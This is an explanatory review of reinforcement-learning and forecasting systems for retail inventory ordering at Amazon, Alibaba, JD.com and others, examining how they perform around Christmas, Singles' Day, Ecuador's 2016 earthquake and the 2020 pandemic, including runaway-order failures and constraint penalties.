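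In a 26-week live trial, Madeka and colleagues randomly assigned each of 10,000 products to the new policy or to Amazon's existing newsvendor system. The new policy reduced stock by 12% (±6 percentage points) and had no detectable effect on revenue. Random assignment makes this strong evidence for the weeks the trial covers, but the paper does not give its dates. A 26-week trial started at a random time of year has about an even chance of including Christmas, and even if this one did, the published figures combine Christmas with all the other weeks.

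Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, dropped the assumption that orders arrive in full. They trained a network on past purchase orders to predict how much of an order will arrive in each following week. An order for 100 units might bring 50 in the second week, 25 in the fourth and nothing more. The prediction depends on order size, so the simulator can represent a supplier that fills small orders completely and large ones only in part.

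They then reported three live trials. The first is the trial Madeka and colleagues described, with a slightly different estimate of the fall in stock. The other two used a policy trained with the new delivery model. All changes are relative to Amazon's existing system.

| Measure | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | no significant change |
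| Sales | no significant change | +3.4% | +1.8% |
| Reward | no significant change | +3.5% | +2.7% |

In the first trial, the policy ordered 31% more units but held less stock and sold the same amount, most likely because suppliers did not deliver much of what it ordered. The later trials, also undated, lasted "several months" and covered thousands of products in the US. Their policies held more stock and sold more, and this time the reward rose as well. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always reduce stock, and the result depends heavily on how the simulator represents suppliers.

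Andaz and colleagues also ran a backtest from February 2019 to February 2020, which does include a Christmas. In a simulator with the new delivery model, the older policy earned 10% more than a newsvendor rule, and the newer one earned 18% more. These figures are also totals for the year, so a few bad weeks around Christmas might not show up in them.

### How DeepStock uses the base-stock rule

Amazon's network outputs an order quantity and has to learn the basic logic of stock control by itself, whereas Alibaba's policy has some of that logic built in. In *DeepStock*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain that standard reinforcement learning was too sensitive to its training settings, such as how far the weights move at each step. Finding good settings takes many attempts, each lasting about 24 hours on Alibaba's data.

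Their network therefore sets a target, and a fixed formula turns it into an order:

order = max(target − inventory position, 0)

This is the base-stock rule, except that the target can change with every order. A second formula builds the target from measures of demand:

target = w₁ × short-term past demand + w₂ × long-term past demand + w₃ × short-term forecast + w₄ × long-term forecast + w₅

The network outputs the five weights, w₁ to w₅, for each order. Its inputs, about 190 in total, include upcoming promotions, the season, the supplier, the lead time and recent trends on social media. As in Amazon's design, multiplying by demand lets one network handle both slow and fast sellers.

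The formulas prevent obvious mistakes early in training. A product with plenty of stock gets a small order or none, and a higher forecast normally leads to a larger order. But the formulas don't limit what the network can eventually learn, since training can produce weights that cancel them out. They therefore don't guarantee sensible orders in conditions unlike the training data, where a learned policy can order far too much.

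Alibaba also trains its policy differently from Amazon. It uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which a second network learns to estimate the future cost of each possible order, and the policy adjusts its orders to lower that estimate. Xie and colleagues compared DDPG with Amazon's method, which calculates gradients through a whole simulated period. They trained both on 50,000 products from July to September 2024 and tested them on 5,000 products from February to April 2025.

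The comparison measured the stockout rate, which is the share of days that end with no stock, and turnover time, which is roughly how many days a unit stays in stock. Removing the two formulas from DDPG raised its stockout rate by 10.1 percentage points and its turnover time by about six days. The best version of Amazon's method had a turnover time 2.8 days shorter than DDPG with both formulas, but its stockout rate was 2.2 points higher. Alibaba treats one point of stockouts as equal to about two days of turnover, so it chose DDPG.

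This test shows that a policy trained in summer can work in spring, but neither period includes Singles' Day, China's largest shopping festival, which centres on 11 November.

### Alibaba's results

Xie and colleagues report three comparisons from live use. The first, a pilot in July 2024, covered 10% of the products that Alibaba imports. Their stockout rate fell by 0.83 percentage points and their turnover time by 9.5 days relative to the other 90%.

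These figures probably overstate the benefit. Alibaba chose the pilot products because they were performing badly and had the most room for improvement. Such products tend to improve anyway, as temporary problems pass, and comparing them with products that were doing better does not remove that effect.

In April 2025, Alibaba extended the policy to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. This left too few products under the old system for a direct comparison, so the company simulated what that system would have ordered, using the actual lead times. The new policy reduced turnover time by one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, with no detectable change in stockouts. Alibaba estimates that the policy reduced the stock it needed by 350 million yuan, about 7% of the average total, and saves 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. These gains are smaller than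 the pilot's but are a better guide to the policy's usual effect, although they depend on the simulation.

The third comparison covers July and August 2025, when Alibaba retrained the policy. Turnover time for imported products was 20% lower than in the same months of 2024, and stockouts were not noticeably worse. Xie and colleagues chose these months because they are relatively calm, with no major promotions that could affect the two years differently. But this choice excludes the conditions in which the policy is most likely to fail, and the comparison does not control for other changes between the two years.

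Rawat considers DeepStock the clearest public example of a learned policy running a whole replenishment operation. He cautions that the evidence comes from the company and has not been independently audited, and that the paper omits many details for confidentiality.

### What the training data contain before Singles' Day

By October 2025, the policy controlled orders for all of the more than one million combinations of product and warehouse that Alibaba manages. That year's Singles' Day sale ran from 15 October to 14 November, according to Caixin Global (2025). Alibaba aims to retrain the policy every month and a half on the latest 90 days of data. If it had retrained on the day the sale began and kept to that schedule, the training data would have been as follows:

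| Retraining date | Data used | Days of the Singles' Day sale in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | 17 July to 14 October | 0 of 90 |
| 1 December 2025 | 2 September to 30 November | 31 of 90 |
| 15 January 2026 | 17 October to 14 January | 29 of 90 |
| 1 March 2026 | 1 December to 28 February | 0 of 90 |

These dates are inferred from the published schedule. Xie and colleagues do not describe how Alibaba prepares the policy for Singles' Day, and the company may add older data or have staff adjust the orders.

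On this schedule, the policy in use during the sale would have no training data from any Singles' Day. The next two versions would have the sale in about a third of their data, although they would order stock for much quieter months. By March, the sale would be gone from the training data. A short window helps a policy adapt to lasting changes, but it also drops the data from every annual event long before the event returns.

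The policy's inputs can supply some of what is missing. They include upcoming promotions, which can signal to the network that a sale is coming. The demand forecasts may also come from a model that uses a longer history. If that model predicts demand will triple, the second formula can raise the target before the first sale day.

How much it raises the target depends on the weights. Suppose a product sells 100 units a day and each order has to cover 14 days, so the right target is 1,400. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the formula uses only one measure of past demand and one forecast. In calm weeks both are 100, and several sets of weights give the right answer:

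| Weight on past demand | Weight on forecast | Target in a calm week | Target before the sale | Target just after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 4,200 |
| 7 | 7 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| 0 | 14 | 1,400 | 4,200 | 1,400 |

Before the sale, past demand is 100 and the forecast is 300. Just after it, past demand is 300 and the forecast is 100. Only the weights in the last row are right in all three cases, but the other weights fit data from calm weeks equally well. Like the four-week mean in the worked example, the weights in the first two rows lead to too little stock before the peak and too much after it.

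In the 90 days before the sale, individual products go on promotion at different times, which gives the network many examples of forecasts that differ from past demand. From these it could learn to rely on the forecast when a promotion is coming. It is uncertain whether this would work in a much larger sale, when suppliers and warehouses are under strain. And if the forecast is wrong, a network that relies on it will order the wrong amount.

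Alibaba's short lead times also help. They are typically five or seven days, and the sale lasts a month, so Alibaba, unlike the retailer in the worked example, can respond to early demand with orders that arrive before the sale ends.

### Why many products do not replace many peaks

Retailers have few past peaks but a great many products, and it might seem that the second could make up for the first. Madeka and colleagues prove a result that appears to support this. They consider a finite set of candidate policies and ask how far each policy's average reward in the replay can be from its true expected reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is no more than

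(R_max − R_min) × T × √(ln(2|Θ|/δ) / (2n))

for every candidate. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in a week, T is the number of weeks, |Θ| is the number of candidates and n is the number of products. The first two factors multiply to the largest difference that could possibly occur. The square root is therefore the error as a share of that maximum, and a value above 1 provides no information.

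The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities. For one policy, the probability that the average over n products is wrong by more than ε times the maximum is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For |Θ| policies, the probability that at least one is wrong by that much is at most 2|Θ|e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root.

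With a million candidate policies, 95% confidence and 80,000 products, the square root is about 0.01. The replay therefore estimates the true reward reliably, even though the policy was chosen from a million options. A real network has far more than a million possible settings of its weights, but this makes little difference because the error grows very slowly with the number of candidates.

But the result requires the products to be independent, and Christmas affects them all at once. Suppose demand next Christmas is 20% higher across the whole shop than in either of the two Christmases in the training data. A policy that learned those two perfectly will order too little of almost everything. Adding another 80,000 products does not help, because their errors go in the same direction and don't cancel out.

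In the extreme case where all products move together, each Christmas counts as a single observation. With two Christmases (n = 2), the square root is about 2.1, so the guarantee is meaningless. Getting the value below 1 would take nine Christmases, and getting it below 0.1 would take 876.

Real products fall between the two extremes. Toys and garden furniture respond differently to Christmas, and part of each product's demand is its own. A standard formula for averages of correlated quantities gives a rough idea of what the 80,000 products are worth. If the correlation between any two products is ρ, they provide as much information about the average as

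n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent products. With a correlation of only 0.01, 80,000 products are worth about 100 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05, they are worth about 20.

Data on many products can still show, for example, that demand for gift sets rises more than demand for batteries at Christmas, or that a deeper discount increases demand more in one category than in another. But the guarantee applies only if the future follows the same distribution as the past, so it does not cover a shock.

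### JD.com's results for a promotion

Unlike the Amazon and Alibaba papers, one from their Chinese competitor JD.com gives separate figures for a major sale. *Supercharged by Advanced Analytics, JD.com Attains Agility, Resilience, and Shared Value* (Hu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's older system, the network that imitates the orders that would have been best in hindsight.

Madeka and colleagues point out a weakness in this approach. An order chosen in hindsight needs no safety stock, because demand is already known. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 100 or 300. The best orders in hindsight are 100 half the time and 300 the other half, so a network trained to match them on average will order 200. But a retailer with a critical ratio of 0.75 should order 300. The error matters most when demand is hardest to predict, as it is around a peak.

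Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, describe a newer JD.com system that adds reinforcement learning. An optimisation model first replays past demand with many order sizes and finds those that need the least stock while keeping lost sales below a limit. A network learns to imitate these reference orders. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network with a reward that gives equal weight to staying close to the reference orders and outperforming them in a simulator.

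The reference orders handle promotions well. They rise sharply on 25 August, about one lead time before a promotion on 9 September, and fall again on 10 September. But the optimisation model calculates them from demand that has already occurred, while the network has to set orders before the same promotion using a 90-day sales forecast and its other inputs.

Zhao and colleagues tested three versions of the network in a simulation of a major promotion, using real JD.com data. The table shows each version's costs relative to the company's existing system.

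| Version | Cost of stockouts | Cost of holding stock | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | −14.7% | −2.9% | −10.0% |
| With reinforcement learning | −14.0% | −3.7% | −9.9% |
| With reinforcement learning and expert decisions | −17.6% | −1.5% | −11.2% |

Reinforcement learning made the network order slightly too little for the promotion, so it held less stock and lost more sales than the version that only imitated the reference orders. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which ordinary periods far outnumber promotions, so the policy learns the balance between cost and availability that suits an ordinary week. They corrected this by training the policy a second time on a small set of human experts' decisions, which led it to build up stock before the surge.

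The difference between the first two versions is small, and a single promotion cannot show whether it would recur. The expert decisions made a larger difference, but if they included buyers' orders for the same promotion, they gave the network part of the answer. All three versions did better than the existing system, including the one that was too cautious, so a policy can be poorly adapted to a peak and still improve on what it replaces.

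The live test of this system ran from 1 to 30 September 2025, several weeks before Singles' Day, so it did not cover the largest sale. The 331 snack products in the test had a turnover time 5.3 days shorter than similar products that stayed on the old system, and they were in stock 2.3% more often. Adjusting for how the two groups had differed a year earlier reduced these gains to 4.1 days and 0.5%.

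### Algorithms and human buyers in a shortage

An earlier test at Alibaba, reported in *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), compared reinforcement-learning policies with the company's own buyers in a more difficult period. It ran from August 2020 to November 2021, during the pandemic, and the buyers could not override the algorithms' orders, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*.

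Human buyers placed larger orders but ran out of stock more often. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, attributes this mainly to suppliers. When every retailer wants more stock, those that place large orders wait longer for delivery. In his example, an order twice the normal size might take 30% longer to arrive, and the share of it that the supplier delivers might fall by 20%. One of the algorithms learned this relationship from data and accounted for it, while the buyers reacted to shortages by ordering even more.

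Amazon's first simulator left out this effect. A policy trained to expect complete deliveries and unchanged lead times could make the same mistake as the buyers. The comparison may also be unfair to the buyers. The algorithms did best on slow-moving products, and if the buyers kept more of the popular ones, some of their extra stockouts came from having the harder task.

The test period includes the 2020 Singles' Day sale, but Chicago Booth's account gives no separate results for it. The account does report that algorithms could not manage products with frequent promotions and price changes on their own, because those orders had to be coordinated with marketing and other departments.

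JD.com also relies on people when supply breaks down. Hu and colleagues report that pandemic restrictions delayed more than 81% of its orders in Jiangsu Province in April 2022. The company built a separate system that monitors halted orders and delivery capacity in each city and assigns the city one of four emergency levels. At the first level above normal, the replenishment department must confirm that suppliers can still deliver.

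## A learned ordering policy tested through Ecuador's 2016 earthquake

A simulation by Amazon researchers shows how learned ordering policies behave in a shock, which the live trials at Amazon and Alibaba do not. Maggiar and colleagues tested such policies on sales records from Corporación Favorita, one of Ecuador's largest grocery retailers, covering the April 2016 earthquake and more than a year afterwards. Most of the policies handled the surge in sales, but some kept ordering more as their stock grew, and their losses were many thousands of times larger than an ordinary week's profit.

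### The sales records

Corporación Favorita released the data for a forecasting competition, and Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023) used it to test ordering policies in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization*. Each series records one product's weekly sales in one store. They left out perishable goods. They also left out any series with zero sales in at least a tenth of its weeks, because a zero may mean the product was out of stock. They picked about 33,000 of the remaining series at random. Average sales rise a little every four or five weeks, probably around payday, and much more at Christmas.

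Alvo and colleagues also dropped the data from mid-April 2016 onwards so that the earthquake would not distort their results. Maggiar and colleagues included those weeks in their test.

The simulation covers only part of what an earthquake does to a retailer. It treats recorded sales as demand, although stockouts in April 2016 may have hidden part of the surge. Its suppliers deliver every order in full and on time, even just after the earthquake. The data contains no costs, so Maggiar and colleagues drew prices and costs at random. The rewards therefore don't represent real amounts of money, and only the differences between policies are meaningful.

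### Training without a Christmas

Maggiar and colleagues designed their first test so that every peak in demand would be unexpected. They trained the policies on the first 42 weeks of 2013. The first 16 weeks provided the initial demand history, and the networks were trained to place orders over the other 26. This period ends in October, so it includes no Christmas, and the networks received no information about the date. Each order took five weeks to arrive.

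The researchers drew random training sets of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 products, 200 of each size. They trained two networks on each set. The plain policy was trained only to maximise its reward, while the constrained policy was also penalised whenever its orders responded to stock in a way that inventory theory rules out.

All the policies then ran on 30,000 products for 162 weeks, starting in the spring of 2014. Those weeks included three Christmases and the earthquake, which struck about two-thirds of the way through. Nobody retrained the policies during the test. This made it harsher than normal practice, since a retailer would be unlikely to leave a policy unchanged for three years after six months of training.

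### How the orders run away

The failure begins when sales jump and the shelves empty. With recent demand high and stock low, the network reasonably places large orders, but they won't arrive for five weeks. If sales have fallen back by then, the deliveries push stock above any level that occurred in training.

So far the policy has behaved much like the four-week mean in the first worked example, which also ordered too much after its peak. A base-stock rule would now order nothing until the surplus had sold. The learned network has no such rule, and at these stock levels its output is essentially noise. If it outputs a large order, stock rises further and the network chooses its next order in a state even less like the training data.

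Maggiar and colleagues show one such run, in which a plain policy was trained on 1,000 products. It held more stock than its constrained counterpart from the start, but its orders stayed under control through two Christmases. The earthquake then set off a loop of ever-larger purchases. For one product, the plain and constrained networks gave very similar orders while stock stayed in its usual range of about 0 to 300 units. Above that range, the plain network kept buying even when stock was already far too high.

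The noise arises because the networks learn by replaying past demand, which corrects their orders only in the states that occur during the replay. When demand is fairly steady, stock stays within a narrow range, so a network can earn a high reward even if its orders outside that range make no sense.

The same researchers had already seen this in simpler tests with artificial, steady demand. A learned policy earned 0.8% more than a base-stock rule with a two-week lead time, and 5.7% more with a seven-week lead time. Yet in some states the two-week policy ordered more when it had more stock, which is never right in that problem. The mistake barely reduced earnings because the policy rarely or never reached those states. A good average score therefore doesn't show what a policy will do with an unusual amount of stock.

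The error can grow without limit because of the function that each hidden unit applies. This function, the exponential linear unit, leaves positive inputs unchanged and flattens negative ones towards −1. If stock keeps rising, each unit's output eventually follows a straight line or levels off, so the network's order also approaches a straight line. Training does little to determine the slope of that line. If it slopes downwards, orders fall to zero and the surplus sells off, but if it slopes upwards, more stock leads to larger orders.

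Suppose customers buy 100 units a week and, for simplicity, orders arrive immediately. Two policies have learned to bring stock up to 300 units, so in a normal week each starts with 200 and orders 100. Neither was trained on stock levels above 300. At those levels, one policy orders nothing, and the other orders half a unit for every unit above 300. A surge in demand has just ended, and late deliveries have left each with 700 units.

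| Week | Upward slope: stock | Upward slope: order | No upward slope: stock | No upward slope: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 200 | 700 | 0 |
| 2 | 800 | 250 | 600 | 0 |
| 3 | 950 | 325 | 500 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,175 | 438 | 400 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,513 | 606 | 300 | 0 |
| 6 | 2,019 | 859 | 200 | 100 |

The second policy is back to normal in week 6. The first has more than 2,000 units and is ordering more than eight weeks' demand at a time.

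Whether the faulty policy recovers depends on the starting level. With 400 units instead of 700, it would order 50, then 25, and return to its usual range in the third week, because sales would exceed orders. The tipping point is 500 units, where orders and sales are both 100. Below that level the fault is barely visible, so a policy can survive ordinary peaks and then fail in a larger one.

Above 500 units, the excess grows by half every week. With a five-week lead time and orders that depended only on the stock on hand, it would grow by about 20% a week, still multiplying about 13,000 times in a year.

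### A few policies ruin the average

Each policy's score is its average weekly reward per product over the test. The table compares the 200 plain and 200 constrained policies at three of the five training sizes.

| Products in training | Plain policies, median | Constrained policies, median | Plain policies, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,119 | 2,134 | −4.37 billion |
| 1,000 | 2,198 | 2,200 | −734,987 |
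| 10,000 | 2,240 | 2,240 | 2,232 |

Over a test period that included three Christmases and the earthquake, a typical plain policy performed about as well as a constrained one. The constrained policies' median was 0.69% higher with 100 products and 0.06% higher with 1,000, and the two medians were practically equal with 10,000.

The means are very different because, unlike medians, they reflect how bad the worst policies are. With 1,000 products, a single policy with an average reward of about −147 million would produce the mean in the table, even if the other 199 all earned 2,198. Maggiar and colleagues do not report how many policies collapsed, but they do report that the constrained policies did not, even when trained on very few products.

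The mean matters more to a retailer than the median, because the retailer trains a network and uses it without knowing whether that network is one of the bad ones. A test on past data will reveal the fault only if stock goes well beyond its normal range during the test.

Training on more products greatly reduces the risk. With 10,000 products, the plain policies' mean was only 0.3% below their median. A larger set probably helps because it contains more products that sell quickly or erratically, so the network trains on a much wider range of stock levels. Amazon's policies trained on tens of thousands of products, so they are less likely to fail this way. A chain that has only a few hundred products, or that trains a separate network for each category, is at greater risk.

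The first test includes no base-stock rule or other simple method, so it doesn't show whether the constrained policies handled the earthquake better than the formula they would replace. It does show that some learned policies fail catastrophically and that a constraint prevents such failures.

### A penalty for the wrong response to stock

The constraint is a limit on how an order may change with the stock a retailer already has. Write q for the order and y for the number of units on hand, or due to arrive in a given week. The condition is

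−1 ≤ ∂q/∂y ≤ 0

where ∂q/∂y is the change in the order for each extra unit of stock. The upper limit means that having more stock is never a reason to buy more. The lower limit means that one extra unit replaces at most one unit of the order. Operations researchers have proved both limits for the best possible policy when sales are lost and orders take time to arrive.

They have also proved that the order should respond more strongly to units due later than to units on the shelf. A unit on the shelf today may sell long before the new order arrives, while one that arrives just before the new order will probably still be unsold. Maggiar and colleagues included this as a further condition.

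During training, they subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a network broke one of these conditions. For a violation of size v, the penalty is

λ × v²

where λ sets how much the penalty counts, and was 1,000,000 in the earthquake test. Suppose a policy normally orders 100 units when it has 200 in stock. With 210 in stock, it may order anything from 90 to 100. If it orders 105, the slope is +0.5, the violation is 0.5 and the penalty is 250,000. If it orders 85, the slope is −1.5 and the penalty is the same. Typical weekly rewards are around 2,200, so training quickly removes such behaviour. A slope of +0.01 costs only 100, which leaves room for small deviations.

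The penalty does little harm in ordinary conditions. In the tests with steady artificial demand, adding it changed the average reward by between +0.07% and −0.26%. The penalty could also make a policy easier to introduce, since managers are unlikely to trust software that orders more of a product because its stock is already high.

However, training applies the penalty only in the states that the policy visits, so a network that never has 700 units in stock is not penalised for a bad order at 700. The method therefore relies on the correct slope continuing beyond the edge of the training data. It did so in this test, most likely because the network's output tends towards a straight line there, but this is not mathematically guaranteed.

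Even if the slope were correct everywhere, the orders could still be the wrong size. A policy that buys 500 units every week, whatever its stock, satisfies both limits, but if customers buy 100, the surplus grows by 400 a week. The upper limit does ensure that, for any given history of demand, the policy never orders more than it would with empty shelves, so stock can grow by a steady amount but not by a steady percentage.

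The conditions also do not cover how the network responds to demand itself. A network trained only on weekly sales of about 100 may order far too much or too little when sales reach 300, because its response depends entirely on what it learned from smaller changes.

A retailer could also build the upper limit into the network by restricting its weights so that its output never rises as stock increases. Maggiar and colleagues decided against this because such networks are either less flexible or hard to train, and because the restriction would not enforce the other conditions. The base-stock rule that Xie and colleagues built into DeepStock serves a similar purpose.

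Another option is to train the policy with excess starting stock. In a separate experiment on returning goods to suppliers, Maggiar and colleagues started some products with up to 20 times their mean demand, because surpluses to return would otherwise have been rare in training. A fixed cap on each order, like the one in the first worked example, would also stop the compounding, without retraining. Maggiar and colleagues did not compare either method with the penalty in the earthquake test.

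### Forecasting first or ordering directly

In the second test, Maggiar and colleagues examined whether a learned policy does better than predict-then-optimise. They used the first 84 weeks of the data, 32 as the starting history and 52 for training. The training weeks run from August 2013 to August 2014 and include one Christmas. The training set included all of the roughly 33,000 products, and both systems received the number of weeks until the next Christmas as an input. Orders arrived immediately.

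The alternative to the learned policy used a similar network to forecast seven quantiles of the coming week's demand, from the 1st to the 99th percentile, and ordered up to the quantile set by the critical ratio. Both systems ran first on the 85 weeks before the earthquake, then on the full 156 weeks ending in August 2017.

| Average weekly reward per product | Predict-then-optimise | Learned policy | Difference |
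|---|---|---|---|
| 85 weeks before the earthquake | 2,412.70 | 2,427.75 | +0.62% |
| All 156 weeks | 2,281.11 | 2,300.59 | +0.85% |

The published averages also imply that, over the last 71 weeks alone, predict-then-optimise earned about 2,124 a week and the learned policy about 2,148, a difference of 1.2%. The learned policy's advantage therefore almost doubled after the earthquake. Those weeks also include a Christmas and a long stretch of ordinary trading, so the earthquake may account for only part of the increase.

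Both systems earned roughly 12% less in those weeks than before. Lower sales may explain some of that fall, so it does not measure how badly either system handled the earthquake. The differences between the two are also small, and Maggiar and colleagues report one trained network of each kind, so it is unclear how much another training run would change the result.

The source of the learned policy's advantage is clearer. It held less stock than the forecasting system throughout, and the gap was widest around Christmas. The forecasting system sets its stock target as if each week stood alone, so it counts only one week's storage cost for an unsold unit. That is a good approximation in ordinary weeks, when a leftover unit reduces the next order, and the rule is optimal as long as the target never falls from one week to the next. But just after Christmas the target drops sharply, and leftover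 units can sit in the warehouse for weeks.

Suppose a missed sale costs $30 and storing a unit costs $1 a week. The critical ratio is 30/31, or 0.97, so the rule stocks for all but the highest 3% of demand. But if a unit left over after Christmas will take ten weeks to sell, each extra unit costs $10. The correct ratio is then 30/40, or 0.75, and the right stock target is much lower. The learned policy can learn this because its reward covers many weeks. Here it handles a known peak better than the rule does, even when the forecast is good.

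The learned policy held less stock but met slightly more of total demand across all 156 weeks, 94.65% against 94.40% for predict-then-optimise. When every product counts equally, predict-then-optimise was very slightly ahead, at 96.71% against 96.68%. The learned policy apparently served fast sellers better and slow sellers slightly worse.

### Why the two tests gave such different results

The results of the second test show no runaway orders, although the paper mentions no slope penalty for that test. Almost everything changed between the two tests, so comparing them can't show whether a calendar and more data are enough to make a learned policy safe in a shock.

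| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Training weeks, after the starting history | 26 | 52 |
| Products in training | 100 to 10,000 | About 33,000 |
| Christmases in training | None | One |
| Calendar input | None | Weeks until Christmas |
| Lead time | Five weeks | None |
| Compared with | Constrained policies | Predict-then-optimise |

The additional products probably matter more than the countdown to Christmas, since runaway orders had already become rare with 10,000 products. The countdown helps with a peak event but contains no information about an earthquake.

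The lack of a lead time also makes the second test much easier. With a five-week delay, a policy can place several large orders before the first one arrives, and together they can take stock far outside its usual range. With no delay, each order arrives before the policy places the next. The policy will still run short in the first week of a shock, but it can restock the following week, and no backlog of late deliveries follows. The second test therefore compares the two designs in the unusual case of a retailer that can correct its mistakes almost immediately.

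### The effect of longer lead times

Alvo and colleagues had earlier tested a learned policy on the same data, without the earthquake, using lead times of four to six weeks. They trained it on about two years of sales and tested it on the following year, with the number of days until Christmas among its inputs. The policy earned up to 22% more than the best of several forecast-based rules, a far larger gap than Maggiar and colleagues found.

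These rules were stronger than the one in Maggiar and colleagues' test. One used the ordinary critical ratio, but two others used quantiles tuned to maximize earnings in simulation. The learned policy's lead shrank as missed sales became more expensive. When a missed sale cost at least nine times as much as a week's storage, on average, the policy earned more than 80% of what a buyer with perfect knowledge of future demand would have earned.

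Alvo and colleagues traced much of the gap to lost sales. A base-stock rule subtracts all expected demand from the stock position, as if customers who find an empty shelf wait for the next delivery. Most of them leave without buying, so the rule underestimates how much stock will be left and orders too much.

Suppose a shop has 100 units, nothing on order and a lead time of two weeks, and expects to sell 150 units a week. With no safety stock, the base-stock target is three weeks' demand, or 450 units, so the shop orders 350. Customers want 300 units during the first two weeks, so the shop sells its 100 and loses 200 sales. When the 350 units arrive, the third week's customers need only 150, which leaves a surplus of 200, equal to the number of lost sales.

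To check this explanation, Alvo and colleagues repeated the test assuming that customers do wait. All the forecast-based rules then came within 5% of the cost of a strong benchmark, and one of the adjusted rules performed about as well as the learned policy. The learned policy's advantage therefore came mainly from handling lost sales rather than from better forecasting. When large stockouts were coming, it also targeted a lower quantile of demand than usual.

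This should matter most in a shock, when shelves empty and the next deliveries are weeks away. A base-stock rule then orders stock to cover sales that have already been lost, while a learned policy can allow for the customers who have left. But long lead times also produce the large surpluses that destabilized some of the plain policies. Neither paper compares the two designs through the earthquake with realistic lead times, so the size of the benefit relative to the risk is unknown.

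## Grocery and delivery predictions in the spring of 2020

The earthquake test took place in a simulator, but in March 2020 the pandemic disrupted prediction software in daily use. Two US delivery companies, Instacart and DoorDash, have described what happened to theirs. Instacart predicts what its shoppers will find on supermarket shelves, and DoorDash predicts demand so that enough couriers are available. Neither company orders stock, so both can act on a corrected prediction within hours, while a retailer has to wait for its deliveries.

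### Instacart's shelf predictions

Instacart's customers order groceries online, and its shoppers collect them from supermarkets. The company doesn't control the stock, so a model estimates the probability that a shopper will find each product in each store. When the probability is low, the app suggests that the customer choose a possible replacement. The model learned from several weeks of records in which shoppers marked items as found or not found. It updated its estimates for hundreds of millions of items about every three hours.

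In mid-March, customers began to stockpile toilet paper, wipes, hand sanitiser, eggs and cheese. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the model's accuracy, as measured by Instacart, fell from 93% to 61%.

The older records caused the errors. If shoppers normally find toilet paper 95% of the time and panic buying cuts that to 20%, the average over the last 28 days is still 84% four days later. The average over the last ten days is 65%, which is still far too high. Instacart's model was more complex than an average, but it relied on the same kind of records. Customers were also ordering more of the products that had run out, so the model's worst errors probably affected more orders than usual.

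Instacart's engineers cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days. Sharath Rao, the company's machine learning director, described this as a trade-off between the volume of data and its freshness. They also updated the estimates every hour and retuned the model's settings. By 9 June, accuracy had recovered to about 85%. It is unclear how much of the recovery came from the shorter training window, because the engineers made several changes at once and the stock on shelves had probably become easier to predict by then.

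Instacart later found a quicker remedy than retraining. *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* explains that the company's models adapt slowly to abrupt shifts because they need many new observations. Instacart therefore adjusts how high an item's estimated probability of being available must be for the app to offer it. Suppose the app normally lists anything above 60%. If a shortage makes the estimates 25 points too high, raising the threshold to 85% hides the items that shoppers are unlikely to find. The estimates are still wrong, but they do less damage while the model gathers new data. The higher threshold also hides some items that are in stock.

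### DoorDash's demand forecasts

DoorDash delivers restaurant meals. Its model forecasts demand for each region and half-hour, and the company uses the forecasts to warn couriers of busy periods and offer them extra pay. Meals arrive late if a forecast is too low, and couriers wait without orders if it is too high.

*Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Cai, 2020) reports that DoorDash's model severely underpredicted demand when restaurants closed their dining rooms. The model had learned that people eat out more from March to May. Its accuracy later recovered somewhat, and Cai, an engineering intern at the company, describes several attempts to improve it.

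Cai improved the forecasts by extending the training data from eight weeks to a full year. Replacing raw dates and times with the day of the week and the time to the nearest meal also helped considerably. Cai separately tried using less data from before the pandemic and less from its volatile first weeks, but both changes made little difference or made the forecasts worse.

DoorDash forecasts a percentile of demand instead of the mean. To score a day's forecasts, it calculates the share of orders that came from regions and half-hours where the forecast was above actual demand. For a forecast of the 80th percentile, for example, this share should be about 80%. In a three-week test, the share was within the company's target range 67% of the time for the old model and 95% of the time for the new one.

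This is a large improvement, but the test doesn't show how the new model would have performed in March. The model's training data already included pandemic demand, and the test lasted only three weeks. When Cai wrote in September 2020, DoorDash was using the new model for half of its predictions and had not yet confirmed the effect on its business.

Instacart improved its predictions with less training data and DoorDash with more. One likely explanation for the difference is that DoorDash's model also receives recent demand as an input, such as demand three or 14 days earlier. When demand doubles, those inputs double too, and the forecast can rise without retraining. The model learns from its training data how demand relates to its inputs, and a year of data covers more situations than eight weeks. Instacart needed to know whether a product was on a particular shelf that day, and records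 from a month earlier were of little help. Instacart also changed its model while shopping habits were still in flux, whereas DoorDash tested its new one after demand had become more predictable.

### Reports of failures elsewhere

Accounts of retail ordering systems from the same weeks are much less detailed. *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models* (Heaven, 2020), published in MIT Technology Review, describes effects on software that manages inventory, sells advertising and screens for fraud. Its one example of a failed ordering system comes from a company that supplies sauces and condiments to retailers in India. Bulk orders broke the company's forecasts, and it needed help to repair its automated inventory system.

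That example relies on the account of Rajeev Sharma, a vice president at the consultancy Pactera Edge, who said the system had never been trained on such a spike. Sharma did not name the company, and the article gives no figures for the error or its cost. A consultancy that repairs such systems hears mostly from companies in trouble, so the case is not evidence of how common these failures were.

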